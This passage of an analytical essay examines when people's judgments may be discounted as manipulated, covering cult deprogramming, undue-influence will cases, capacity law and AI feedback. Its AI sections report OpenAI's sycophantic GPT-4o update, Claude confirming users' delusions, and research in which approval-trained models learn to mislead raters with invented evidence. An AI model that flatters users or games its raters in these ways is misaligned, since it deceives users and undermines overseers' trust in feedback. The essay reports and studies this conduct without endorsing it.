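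Some studies have found that a low opinion of strangers leads people to support censorship, but a meta-analysis that Altay and Acerbi cite found that the effect is small at best. A low opinion of strangers can also lead people to protect others by correcting false claims.

Together, the experiments show that both the diagnoser's own views and evidence about method affect the diagnosis. We cannot infer from them how often a diagnosis made in a real dispute is wrong. The surveys asked people about strangers, techniques and hypothetical policies, and did not ask them to pick out which of several people somebody had manipulated. The stakes were low, and participants did little investigation. A judge who hears weeks of testimony might do better than a volunteer who spends a few minutes on a questionnaire.

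### Converts and deprogrammers

In the 1970s, thousands of young Americans joined new religious movements such as the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies after its Korean founder, the preacher Sun Myung Moon. Many gave up their studies and careers, moved into communal houses and raised money in the street. Some parents concluded that the movements had brainwashed their children, and they hired deprogrammers. The best known, Ted Patrick, would seize a convert or have the family do it, hold the person in a house or motel room, and argue for days against the group's teaching.

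A deprogrammer considered the work finished when the convert gave up the faith. Until then, he kept the convert locked in and took any resistance as a sign of how deep the brainwashing had gone. The diagnosis was self-sealing, since only agreement could end it.

Kidnapping an adult is a crime, so some parents asked courts for legal custody of their adult children. California allowed judges to appoint a conservator, a kind of guardian, for anyone likely to be deceived by "artful or designing persons", a rule meant mainly for people who could not look after their property. In 1977 a San Francisco judge used it to place five adult members of the Unification Church in their parents' custody for 30 days. The state's Court of Appeal overturned the orders in Katz v. Superior Court.

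The court reasoned that the phrase has some meaning when someone loses property, because people can measure the loss. For religious beliefs, it thought it would be difficult or impossible to establish "a universal truth against which deceit and imposition can be measured". It also suggested that a judge who attributes a conversion to coercion rather than faith is judging the faith itself. The court left room for the state to act when a mental disability made someone unable to care for himself, but required the usual legal protections first.

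One of the five, Barbara Underwood, later left the church and wrote *Hostage to Heaven* (1979) with her mother, where she endorsed her parents' view of what had happened to her. That is some evidence that they were right about her. But she had been through a deprogramming, so her agreement with them, too, came after an intense effort to persuade her.

The sociologist Eileen Barker tested the idea of brainwashing more directly, by following people from their first contact with the church. *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) reports on 1,017 people who attended its two-day residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 10% joined as full-time members, and most of those left within about two years, so fewer than 5% of the original group remained. Barker also found that the people who seemed most suggestible tended not to join, or soon left, although they should have been the most likely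 to join and stay if the church's technique worked by exploiting weakness.

Her figures refute the claim that the workshops were irresistible, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that the church exploited some of those who joined. Fraudulent emails fool far fewer than one in ten of the people who receive them, but the people they fool are still victims. To find out whether the workshops exploited anyone, researchers would need to know what the recruits had heard about the church, what pressure members put on them, and whether they would have joined without it.

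Even former members' accounts of manipulation depend partly on how they left. Trudy Solomon (1981) surveyed 100 former members of the Unification Church, and those who had more contact with deprogrammers and anti-cult groups were more likely to say the church had brainwashed them. Stuart Wright (1984) interviewed 45 people who had left new religious movements on their own initiative, and only about 9% described themselves as duped or brainwashed. Deprogramming may have taught people to describe their past this way, or families may have called in deprogrammers for the most deeply manipulated members. Neither study assigned people at random, so neither can rule out the second explanation.

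The psychologist Margaret Singer, who had interviewed many former members, believed that some groups used systematic techniques of control. The American Psychological Association asked her to lead a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. In May 1987 the association's board for social and ethical responsibility refused to endorse the task force's report, saying that it "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" needed for endorsement. The board did not rule out coercive persuasion, though opponents of the brainwashing theory often cite its decision as a refutation. It said that it did not have enough information to take a position, and earlier that year the association had joined and then withdrawn from a court brief that attacked the theory.

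Meanwhile, the diagnosis spread to people outside anything usually called a cult. In 1981 the parents of Stephanie Riethmiller, a young woman in Ohio, paid deprogrammers who seized her and held her in Alabama for about a week. Her parents believed that the woman she lived with controlled her mind and had drawn her into a lesbian relationship. In 1991 the mother of Jason Scott, who was 18, hired the deprogrammer Rick Ross to detach him from a Pentecostal church in Washington State that belonged to an established denomination. After several days Scott pretended to be convinced, and he escaped when his captors relaxed. A jury later awarded him nearly $5 million. His pretence, like that of the villagers James Scott studied in Sedaka, shows that a captive's agreement is weak evidence of what he believes.

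Because these cases are notorious, we can't infer from them what share of deprogrammings involved people who were under no unusual pressure. But they do show that the idea of mind control, as parents and deprogrammers used it, did not distinguish a coercive sect from an ordinary church or a relationship the parents disliked.

### Groups that did coerce people

On 18 November 1978, more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. About 300 were children, many of them poisoned by adults. Armed guards surrounded the pavilion where the deaths took place. For more than a year, relatives had warned that Jones was holding people there against their will. An official who dismissed all those warnings as families' dislike of an unusual religion would have made a terrible mistake.

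A more recent case shows that investigators can establish coercion without judging anyone's beliefs. Keith Raniere led NXIVM, an organisation in New York State that sold self-improvement courses. Women in a secret group within it handed over compromising photographs and confessions as "collateral", and others in the group made them obey by threatening to release it. In 2019 a jury convicted Raniere of crimes that included sex trafficking and forced labour conspiracy. Jurors could weigh the evidence of the photographs and threats without deciding whether his teachings were any good.

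Deception about facts also leaves evidence. In Molko v. Holy Spirit Association (1988), two former members of the Unification Church said that recruiters had hidden the group's identity from them and denied that it was religious. The California Supreme Court allowed them to sue for fraud. Evidence can settle whether the recruiters lied about who they were, but not whether Moon's theology deserved belief. A court that can only investigate such lies will miss groups that wear people down without lying to them.

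### Undue influence over a will

Courts have long set aside wills because someone exploited the person who made them (the testator), who is dead by the time of the dispute and can't be questioned. American courts commonly consider whether the testator was susceptible to influence, whether the accused had the opportunity to exert it and was disposed to do so, and whether the will looks like the result. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of the law, influence is undue if it overcame the testator's free will and produced a gift that the testator would not otherwise have made.

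The first three elements concern the people involved and how they behaved. The fourth lets a court treat the content of the will as evidence of what caused it. The Restatement also lists suspicious circumstances that can help shift the burden of proof, and one is that a reasonable person would regard the gift as "unnatural, unjust, or unfair". A judge who applies this standard has to consider what people ought to do with their money.

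In re Kaufmann's Will, a New York case from 1964, is the standard example of how a diagnosis of manipulation can go wrong. Robert Kaufmann, from a wealthy jewellery family, lived with Walter Weiss, a lawyer, for about ten years and left him most of his estate. In a letter written in 1951 and left for his relatives, Kaufmann explained why, saying that Weiss had encouraged him to paint and had given him peace of mind and a healthy sexual life. When Kaufmann died in 1959, his brother challenged the will. Two juries found undue influence, and the appeal court upheld the second verdict. The court treated the letter as evidence against Weiss, describing the gratitude in it as "utterly unreal, highly exaggerated".

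The court also had evidence that Weiss managed Kaufmann's money and household, and that Kaufmann had drifted away from relatives once close to him. But the same is often true of spouses, and courts don't usually presume undue influence from a marriage. The legal scholar Jeffrey Sherman argued in 1981 that courts were quicker to find undue influence when a gay man left his estate to his partner. If Kaufmann had written the same letter about a wife, few judges would have doubted that his gratitude was real. Instead, the court treated his explanation of his own choice as evidence of the influence, much as deprogrammers treated a convert's denial.

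Two legal scholars argued that the problem went well beyond one case. Melanie Leslie's *The Myth of Testamentary Freedom* (1996) examined reported American decisions from the second half of the 1980s and concluded that many courts upheld wills more readily when the wills provided for the people the judges thought had the best moral claim, usually close relatives. Judges found ways to be strict with wills that left relatives out and forgiving with wills that did not. Ray Madoff's *Unmasking Undue Influence* (1997) argued that the undue influence doctrine works like forced heirship, the rule in some countries that reserves part of an estate for the family. In her view, it protects the wishes of people who leave their money in the expected way and puts other people's wishes at risk.

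Leslie's and Madoff's evidence comes from reported cases, which are not typical. Most wills never reach a court, many disputes settle, and published opinions come mainly from appeals. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation. If unrelated carers and new friends exploit testators more often than children do, courts that follow the evidence will strike down unconventional wills more often. It is hard to separate the two explanations by counting outcomes, because no one knows which of the disputed wills resulted from exploitation. Leslie's and Madoff's reading is the more convincing of the two where judges gave their moral views as reasons, as the court did with Kaufmann's letter.

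The innocent explanation also justifies less than it seems to. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 wills favour relatives and 100 favour outsiders, and that exploitation produced 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. A will favouring an outsider is five times as likely to be exploited, so a court may reasonably examine it more closely. But if the court rejected every such will, it would discard 90 sound wills to catch 10 exploited ones. It would also miss most of the exploited wills, the 18 that favoured relatives.

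English courts have defined undue influence over wills more narrowly. In Hall v Hall (1868) the judge told the jury that pressure invalidates a will if it overpowers the testator's volition "without convincing the judgment". Someone may therefore appeal to a testator's affection, gratitude or pity, or argue for a larger share. Whoever challenges the will has to show coercion, not just that the will is strange or unfair. But coercion usually happens in private, and the testator, who would be the best witness, is dead, so some people who bullied a dying relative certainly keep the money.

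### The right to make an unwise decision

For living people, the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, says that nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Everyone is presumed capable unless an assessor shows that an impairment of the mind or brain leaves the person unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision.

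The word "merely" matters because an unwise decision can still prompt an inquiry. Under the Act's code of practice, repeated unwise decisions that put someone at serious risk, or a decision that is quite out of character, may be a reason to investigate further. An odd choice isn't enough to settle the inquiry, though, because the assessor still has to find something wrong with how the person decides.

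An assessor can get around the rule by concluding that a patient who disagrees about a risk has failed to "weigh" it, which turns her disagreement into evidence of incapacity. Something like this happened to an 82-year-old woman known in court as KK, who had Parkinson's disease and dementia and wanted to leave a nursing home and return to her bungalow. Every professional who assessed her, including an independent expert, concluded that she could not make that decision. In 2012 Mr Justice Baker heard from KK herself and disagreed. He found that nobody had given her a full account of the care she could receive at home, so the assessors had faulted her for failing to weigh options they had not properly explained. He warned that professionals who want to protect someone may let that wish affect their assessment of her capacity.

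The rule holds even when the decision is fatal. In 2015 another judge found that a woman who refused kidney dialysis was capable of making that decision, and she died soon afterwards. She had valued a glamorous life, feared growing old and poor, and told people she had lost her "sparkle". The judge acknowledged that many people would think her decision unwise and some would think it immoral.

Respect for unwise decisions can also become an excuse for neglect. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2014 found that care staff widely misunderstood the presumption of capacity, and sometimes used it to justify doing nothing while vulnerable adults came to harm. Yongjie Yon and colleagues (2017) pooled 52 studies from 28 countries and estimated that 6.8% of people aged 60 and over had suffered financial abuse in the previous year. Many victims are mentally capable but depend on the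 person exploiting them, so a test that looks only for impairment will class them as free to choose.

The English courts faced this problem in DL v A Local Authority (2012). A man in his fifties lived with his parents, who were 85 and 90. The local authority said he had assaulted and threatened them, controlled who could visit, and pressed his father to transfer the house to him. Both parents had mental capacity at the start of the case, so the Mental Capacity Act did not apply. The Court of Appeal held that judges could still protect adults with capacity when coercion or undue influence had kept them from deciding freely. Judges have mostly used this power to restrain the person applying the pressure, for example by forbidding him to threaten his parents or keep visitors away. The parents can then decide for themselves about the house.

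## Users and raters of AI systems whose approval was discounted

In the DL case, judges could restrain the son and leave the parents to decide about their own house. A company that runs an AI system is in a worse position to protect its users, because it built the system that may be exploiting them and also decides whether to count their judgments. It can use their approval to train the next version, discount it as the product of flattery, or withdraw the system they liked. OpenAI did all three with one model in less than a year.

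### An update that users liked

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too easily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began rolling back the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

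OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, or scores, and for this update it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights alone can produce this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' thumbs ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.82 to 0.74. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.78 to 0.74, although nobody's opinion of either reply has changed.

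OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI's case for discounting its users' approval is one of the better-supported ones. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the company did not invent the standard afterwards to explain away an inconvenient result. It could also describe how training might have produced the flattery. But it did not publish how often users had approved of false or harmful replies, and some users may simply have enjoyed a friendlier model.

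OpenAI concluded that it should give testers' impressions more weight, even when users' ratings look good. One correct hunch is weak evidence for that policy, because companies seldom publish cases where testers disliked a model and users were right to like it.

In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This remedy discounts users' immediate judgments in favor of their later ones, so users still make the final judgment, whereas relying on expert testers leaves it to the company's staff.

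### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

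Some people took users' protests over losing the model as proof of harm. A contributor to *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, compared OpenAI to a cigarette company that had cut off its addicts and then "unfortunately caved". If every complaint about losing the model shows how addictive it was, no user can object without confirming the diagnosis. The newsletter Platformer, in *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, noted that people without delusions could also form powerful bonds with a model, and concluded that companies should give users several months' notice and as much control as possible.

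In September OpenAI confirmed that it had been overriding some users' choice of model less visibly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the head of ChatGPT acknowledged that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected a different one. The company had a serious reason, since someone in crisis may be unable to judge which model will respond safely. But the switch depended on the subject of the conversation, and many people who discuss a bereavement or a divorce are able to choose a chatbot for themselves.

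OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, having announced the decision on 29 January, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026). Software developers could still use a version of it. OpenAI explained that newer models offered more warmth and more ways to adjust their personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say that GPT-4o's admirers had poor judgment.

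The #keep4o movement replied in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI's 0.1% was a share of roughly 800 million weekly users, it represents about 800,000 people. If, hypothetically, one user in twenty could select the model, the share among people with a choice would be 2%. That is still a small minority, and a company may stop selling a product that few people use without claiming that those people were fooled.

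### Reasons that attachment does and does not explain

There were reports of serious harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who killed himself at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, had encouraged him over months of conversation. The company denied responsibility. If proved, such a case would be a strong reason to change or withdraw a model. But it would be little evidence that a novelist who liked working with the same model had been exploited, because a product can harm some people and serve others well.

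Several researchers have studied the protesters' posts. Lai examined 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence on it, for example in creative work. Naito's *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) analysed 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones.

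Wu collected far more material, 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and sorted them with a smaller relative of GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Wu allowed each post at most two reasons, so the figures probably understate how many motives people had.

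Everyone in these samples chose to post under a hashtag or complain in public. The posts in Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and those in Wu's from 6,270. The samples show what the protesters said, but not what most GPT-4o users felt.

Attachment explains some of the reasons well, since people who wrote of grief or of losing a friend were describing it directly. Wu found that 63% of posts about personal support or a shared working history also cited trust or the relationship, so even practical help had become personal for many people.

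It explains the complaints about choice less well. In Lai's sample, posts that explicitly described a loss of choice were about twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights (30.6% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of friendship and grief. Only 72 posts explicitly described the loss, and Lai grouped posts by matching words, so part of the result may just be that people who complain about lost choice tend to mention rights. But Wu found the same separation on a larger scale. About a third of the posts that appealed to rights gave no other reason.

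The petition *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* argued that people who pay for a service should choose which model they use. Readers can judge that argument without knowing how the signatories felt about GPT-4o. Similarly, a tenant who loves her flat may still be right that the landlord gave too little notice.

Naito treats attachment mainly as an obstacle that shortens the time companies and regulators have to change a system without a backlash. This concern has some merit, because a company that discovers a dangerous fault needs to be able to correct it quickly. But if officials record every objection as attachment, they will miss objections about notice or money. Naito does recommend gradual changes and a period when old and new models are both available, which would meet some of the protesters' demands.

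The #keep4o movement rejected the labels "addiction" and "delusion" and said that neurodivergent people relied on GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. Some of its evidence is poor. It ran its own survey of 604 people, who were presumably more devoted to the model than most, and reported that 47% of those who used the model for accessibility had therapists who approved. It also cited Lai as proof that removing the model causes a neurological form of bereavement, but Lai analysed the wording of posts and warned against reading the associations as causes. However, the quality of this evidence doesn't show whether the people citing it are addicted.

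### A test of whether newer models had lost empathy

The protesters' claim that the newer models were cold and had lost GPT-4o's empathy was partly a factual one. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tried to test it with measurements instead of asking what was wrong with the people who made it.

Researchers wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, including ones with a lonely retiree and a 17-year-old who had self-harmed, and ran each five times with three OpenAI models. An AI judge then scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on empathy and five other qualities. The average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, with no statistically significant differences.

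Other scores did change. Crisis recognition improved from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In the conversation with the 17-year-old, GPT-4o's crisis recognition score fell to 3.6 in the early turns, when the teenager first disclosed the self-harm, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. These results give some support to OpenAI's worry about leaving vulnerable people with GPT-4o, but they also raise a concern about GPT-5-mini, which more often gave advice that it should have left to a professional.

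The result on empathy is much weaker. All three models scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. Nobody had checked the AI judge against human clinicians, and it belongs to a product that Michael Keeman's company sells. The conversations were scripted and had no prior history, while many protesters missed a model they had talked to for months. GPT-5-mini was also not the model that OpenAI offered as GPT-4o's replacement. The GPT-4o in the test may itself have differed from the later version that people used in ChatGPT, because Wu notes that OpenAI never published a fixed copy of that version.

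OpenAI had acknowledged that people preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" and said it had changed later models in response. So users probably did notice a real difference, even if "empathy" was the wrong word for it or referred to something the judge didn't score.

Keeman and Keeman took the users' claim seriously enough to measure it, but they then explain it as a mistake caused by biased memory. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it sometimes produced unusually moving replies, and that people remember the best moments of an experience better than the average ones. This may be true, but they didn't test it on any users. Their own figures also count against it, since o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's and nobody campaigned to save o4-mini. They reply that few ordinary users had talked to o4-mini.

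### Approval of conversations that might distort a user's judgment

The company that makes a chatbot has far more evidence about its users than anyone who reads their public posts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude models classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them.

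They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, value judgments are "inauthentic" to their own values, or actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might falsely convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might unconsciously pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment, or the reverse. Or, at her request, it might write a public comment that fails to express her view.

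The definition doesn't favour either side of the argument about the forest, which is an advantage over Nussbaum's list or the Restatement's "unnatural" gifts. Its weakness is that transcripts don't show what someone's authentic values are. The researchers recognise this, so they mainly rated the potential for disempowerment, such as whether users were handing moral judgments over to the assistant.

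Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgments.

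Most flagged conversations showed no sign that the user's beliefs had actually been distorted, which is a reason not to discount the approval of everyone in them. Sharma and colleagues describe about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. Signs of actual distortion appeared in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 720, which is roughly one in ten of those flagged. The real share is probably higher, because people don't always come back to tell the chatbot what happened, but nobody knows how much higher.

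The classification is also fairly loose. More than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that rated every case "mild" would be within one level of the human rating on all but the severe cases.

The standard is also open to dispute. A conversation gets the best rating for value judgments if the assistant helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. The researchers connect this ideal with Carl Rogers's psychotherapy, and many people don't share it. Someone who takes a moral question to a rabbi or an older relative may want a ruling. If she asks Claude for one in the same way, she may be following her values closely, although she may also be choosing a poor authority.

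Sharma and colleagues then looked at a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for all three types, and the patterns were consistent across subjects. A developer that trained a model on those ratings alone would reward the behaviour that worries the researchers, much as OpenAI did in April 2025.

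Each rating covered a whole conversation, and the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply, so the ratings don't show that people approved because their judgment was distorted. A person who received a complete draft of a difficult message may have been grateful for it.

The users' later reactions help separate these possibilities. People who sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", gave ratings well below average. These users themselves reported that something had gone wrong, so discounting their earlier satisfaction means agreeing with them. But this evidence is biased, because people whose borrowed words led to a reconciliation had less reason to call them inauthentic than people whose words led to a rejection.

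Users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, and most of them went on believing. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion "remained unrecognized", which is very likely right for many of the cases they describe. Some users had come to think that dead people were alive and stalking them, or that intelligence agencies were coordinating a campaign against them, and Claude had told them it was "CONFIRMED".

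The reason for treating these users' continued belief as distortion is that the beliefs are almost certainly false. Their persistence isn't further evidence, because people who are right also keep their beliefs. The same group of cases included beliefs about a love interest's hidden feelings, which a model can't check from one side's account of the romance. If regret counts as a sign of distortion, and continued belief counts as unnoticed distortion, then neither reaction can clear a conversation once the classifier has flagged it. The original judgment that the belief was false therefore has to be well supported without relying on the user's reaction.

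The researchers suggest that the higher ratings might show a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but that they "could also reflect a robust human desire to defer". They add that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering, and compare it with children deferring to parents and adults knowingly entering relationships in which they give up authority. If people are being flattered into error, a developer should stop rewarding the flattery. But if they want to be told what to do and would still want it after thinking it over, refusing them overrides a considered preference, and the developer needs a reason other than their supposed confusion.

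### Raters who approve of wrong answers

Developers also discount the judgments of paid raters, who often judge tasks that have a right answer. Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment with failing programs is still the clearest demonstration that training a model on approval can lead it to exploit such raters.

The model could mislead raters without intending to, because training on approval removes the mistakes they would catch and leaves the others. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong programs, and raters catch 70 and approve 30. If training replaces 40 of the detectable failures with undetectable ones, the model is no more accurate, but raters now approve 70 of its 100 wrong programs.

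In the companion experiment on stories, the trained model learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. This is less surprising because the model usually saw little of each story.

Developers now often also train models on examples generated from written principles, although Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback still plays a central part. They tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which serve as the second model in RLHF, would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best from larger and larger samples. This selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The preference model therefore seems safer than raw thumbs-up data, but it did not correct the problem.

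### Longer answers and tidier formatting

Many raters like long answers with headings, bullet points and bold type. Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that rewarding a model for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in the settings they studied. In 2024 the team behind Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, estimated how much length and formatting affected the votes. When they adjusted for this, some models fell several places in the ranking and others rose.

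Raters who prefer long answers with lists may find lists easier to read and want more detail. They may also be using length as a shortcut, taking it as a sign of care without reading to the end. The urn example showed that relying on a crude shortcut isn't necessarily a mistake. Before anyone trained models to write at length, longer answers probably did tend to be more thorough. Once developers reward length directly, it becomes a much weaker sign of thoroughness, and the shortcut starts to mislead raters. The same person's preference for length can therefore be reasonable with one model and exploited by another.

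Researchers can to some extent distinguish raters who like long answers from those who use length as a shortcut for judging quality. They can pad an answer with repetition, show it to raters beside the original, and then point out the padding. Raters who switch to the original had been using length as a shortcut, and those who still prefer the padded version like longer answers. When the question is factual, researchers can also check whether people who read the long answer understand the subject better afterwards. Adjusting every vote in a ranking for length takes less work, but it discounts people who wanted detail along with those who were impressed by length.

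AI judges can be swayed by the style of a reply, as human raters can. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which people rated GPT-4's replies about 31% more empathetic than human replies, although GPT-4's relied on flattery, emojis and stock reassurance. They also cite a study in which apologetic wording changed AI judges' preferences about safety by up to 98%. A developer that discounts people's ratings and uses an AI judge instead may still be relying on an exploitable judge.

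### Ratings that may not be opinions

People often answer questions on which they have no settled view, which is a reason to discount their ratings without accusing anyone of exploitation. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers have spent years improving how they combine ratings and very little time asking whether the ratings express preferences at all.

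Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They looked for the same inconsistency in two collections of ratings of AI prompts and replies, both on a 100-point scale. They compared each person's ratings of very similar items and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 20% of the pairs in one collection and 36% in the other.

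In 44 of these cases the rater had seen exactly the same exchange more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues class the first as a non-attitude, meaning the rater had no preference to measure, and the second as a preference the rater constructed on the spot, since the reply could look either balanced or evasive. They put 25 of the 44 cases in the first category and 14 in the second.

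The researchers sort the cases partly by whether the content gives people any basis for a preference, so it is not an independent finding that all the inconsistent ratings of greetings were non-attitudes. The inconsistency itself is solid evidence, and it doesn't depend on whether the researcher agrees with the rater.

Discounting inconsistent raters can still favour one side. In the collection of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They took this as a sign that inconsistency makes raters too permissive, and that ordinary averaging builds the mistake into AI systems.

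Some raters may be consistent simply because they are strict about everything. Someone who gives every prompt 100 never contradicts himself, so a consistency test favors such raters over those who make distinctions and sometimes waver. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better models. Dropping a rating that ranges from 10 to 100 seems harmless when the prompt is a greeting. But on a contested question about harm, a developer would be changing nearly one verdict in five based on a test that doesn't measure whether anyone is right.

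### How a filter can change the winner

Some filters score raters by how much they agree with other raters. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues applied one called CrowdTruth to two collections of comments that Americans had rated as offensive or toxic. They removed everyone with a very low score, which excluded 9 Republicans, 8 Democrats and 8 independents from one collection and 12 Republicans, 3 Democrats and 2 independents from the other.

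We can't tell whether the second result was unfair without knowing how many people from each group took part and how carefully they worked. But the filter also made the remaining Republicans look much more united. A standard measure of their agreement with one another, which runs up to 1, rose from 0.185 to 0.307. Pandita and colleagues, who describe the filter as an algorithm "designed to dissolve disagreements", were not surprised, since it works by removing people who disagree.

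The damage a filter does depends mostly on whether it makes the same mistakes on both sides. Suppose 1,000 raters compare two answers, and 550 prefer A and 450 prefer B. Adversarial inputs produced 10% of the votes on each side, so 55 votes for A and 45 for B are exploited. If we could remove exactly those, A would win by 495 to 405.

The developer's filter catches 80% of exploited votes, but it also flags 25% of the sound votes for A and only 5% of the sound votes for B. Perhaps its designers preferred B and chose examples of manipulated reasoning that sounded like the arguments A's supporters make. The filter removes 44 exploited and about 124 sound votes for A, and 36 exploited and about 20 sound votes for B. That leaves about 382 votes for A and 394 for B, so B wins.

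Of the 168 votes that the filter removed from A, only 44 (about a quarter) were exploited, compared with nearly two thirds of those it removed from B. If it had wrongly flagged 5% on each side, A would have won by about 481 to 394. Nobody cast a vote on anyone else's behalf, but discounting these votes reversed the raters' verdict, which amounts to overriding it.

Now suppose that A again gets 550 votes and B gets 450, but a trick in A's answer produced 200 of A's votes, and nothing exploited the raters who chose B. A therefore has 350 sound votes and B has 450. A filter that catches 80% of exploited votes and wrongly flags 5% of sound votes on each side leaves about 372 votes for A and 428 for B, so B wins again, this time correctly.

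| | Biased filter: A | Biased filter: B | Fair filter: A | Fair filter: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 550 | 450 | 550 | 450 |
| Exploited votes | 55 | 45 | 200 | 0 |
| Exploited votes removed | 44 | 36 | 160 | 0 |
| Sound votes removed | 124 | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Votes left | 382 | 394 | 372 | 428 |

An outsider who saw only the votes cast and the votes left could hardly tell the two cases apart. In both, A led by 100 votes, the filter removed many more votes from A than from B, and B came out ahead. The fair filter removed slightly more of A's votes than the biased one did, so a rule against lopsided removals would have rejected the fair filter too. The cases differ in the two middle rows, which show how many of the removed votes were exploited, and the developer can't fill those in by looking at who voted for what. Someone would have to check a sample of the removed votes by a method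 that ignores which answer the rater chose.

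## An election annulled because voters were said to be manipulated

Because the ballot is secret, nobody can sample the votes in a national election and check which were sound. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court decided that a campaign had manipulated voters in favour of one presidential candidate. It discarded every vote, more than nine million in all.

### Two rulings in four days

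Călin Georgescu, a nationalist critic of NATO who had been almost unknown a few weeks earlier, came first in the opening round on 24 November 2024. He ran without party backing and won more than 2 million votes, or 22.94%, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*. Elena Lasconi, a pro-European liberal, came second, and the two were due to meet in a runoff on 8 December.

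On 28 November the Supreme Council of National Defence, which the president chairs, announced that one candidate had received massive exposure and preferential treatment on TikTok. It did not publish its evidence. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount after a losing candidate complained, and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes behind the council's announcement. On 6 December, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff, the court's nine judges unanimously annulled the whole election on their own initiative.

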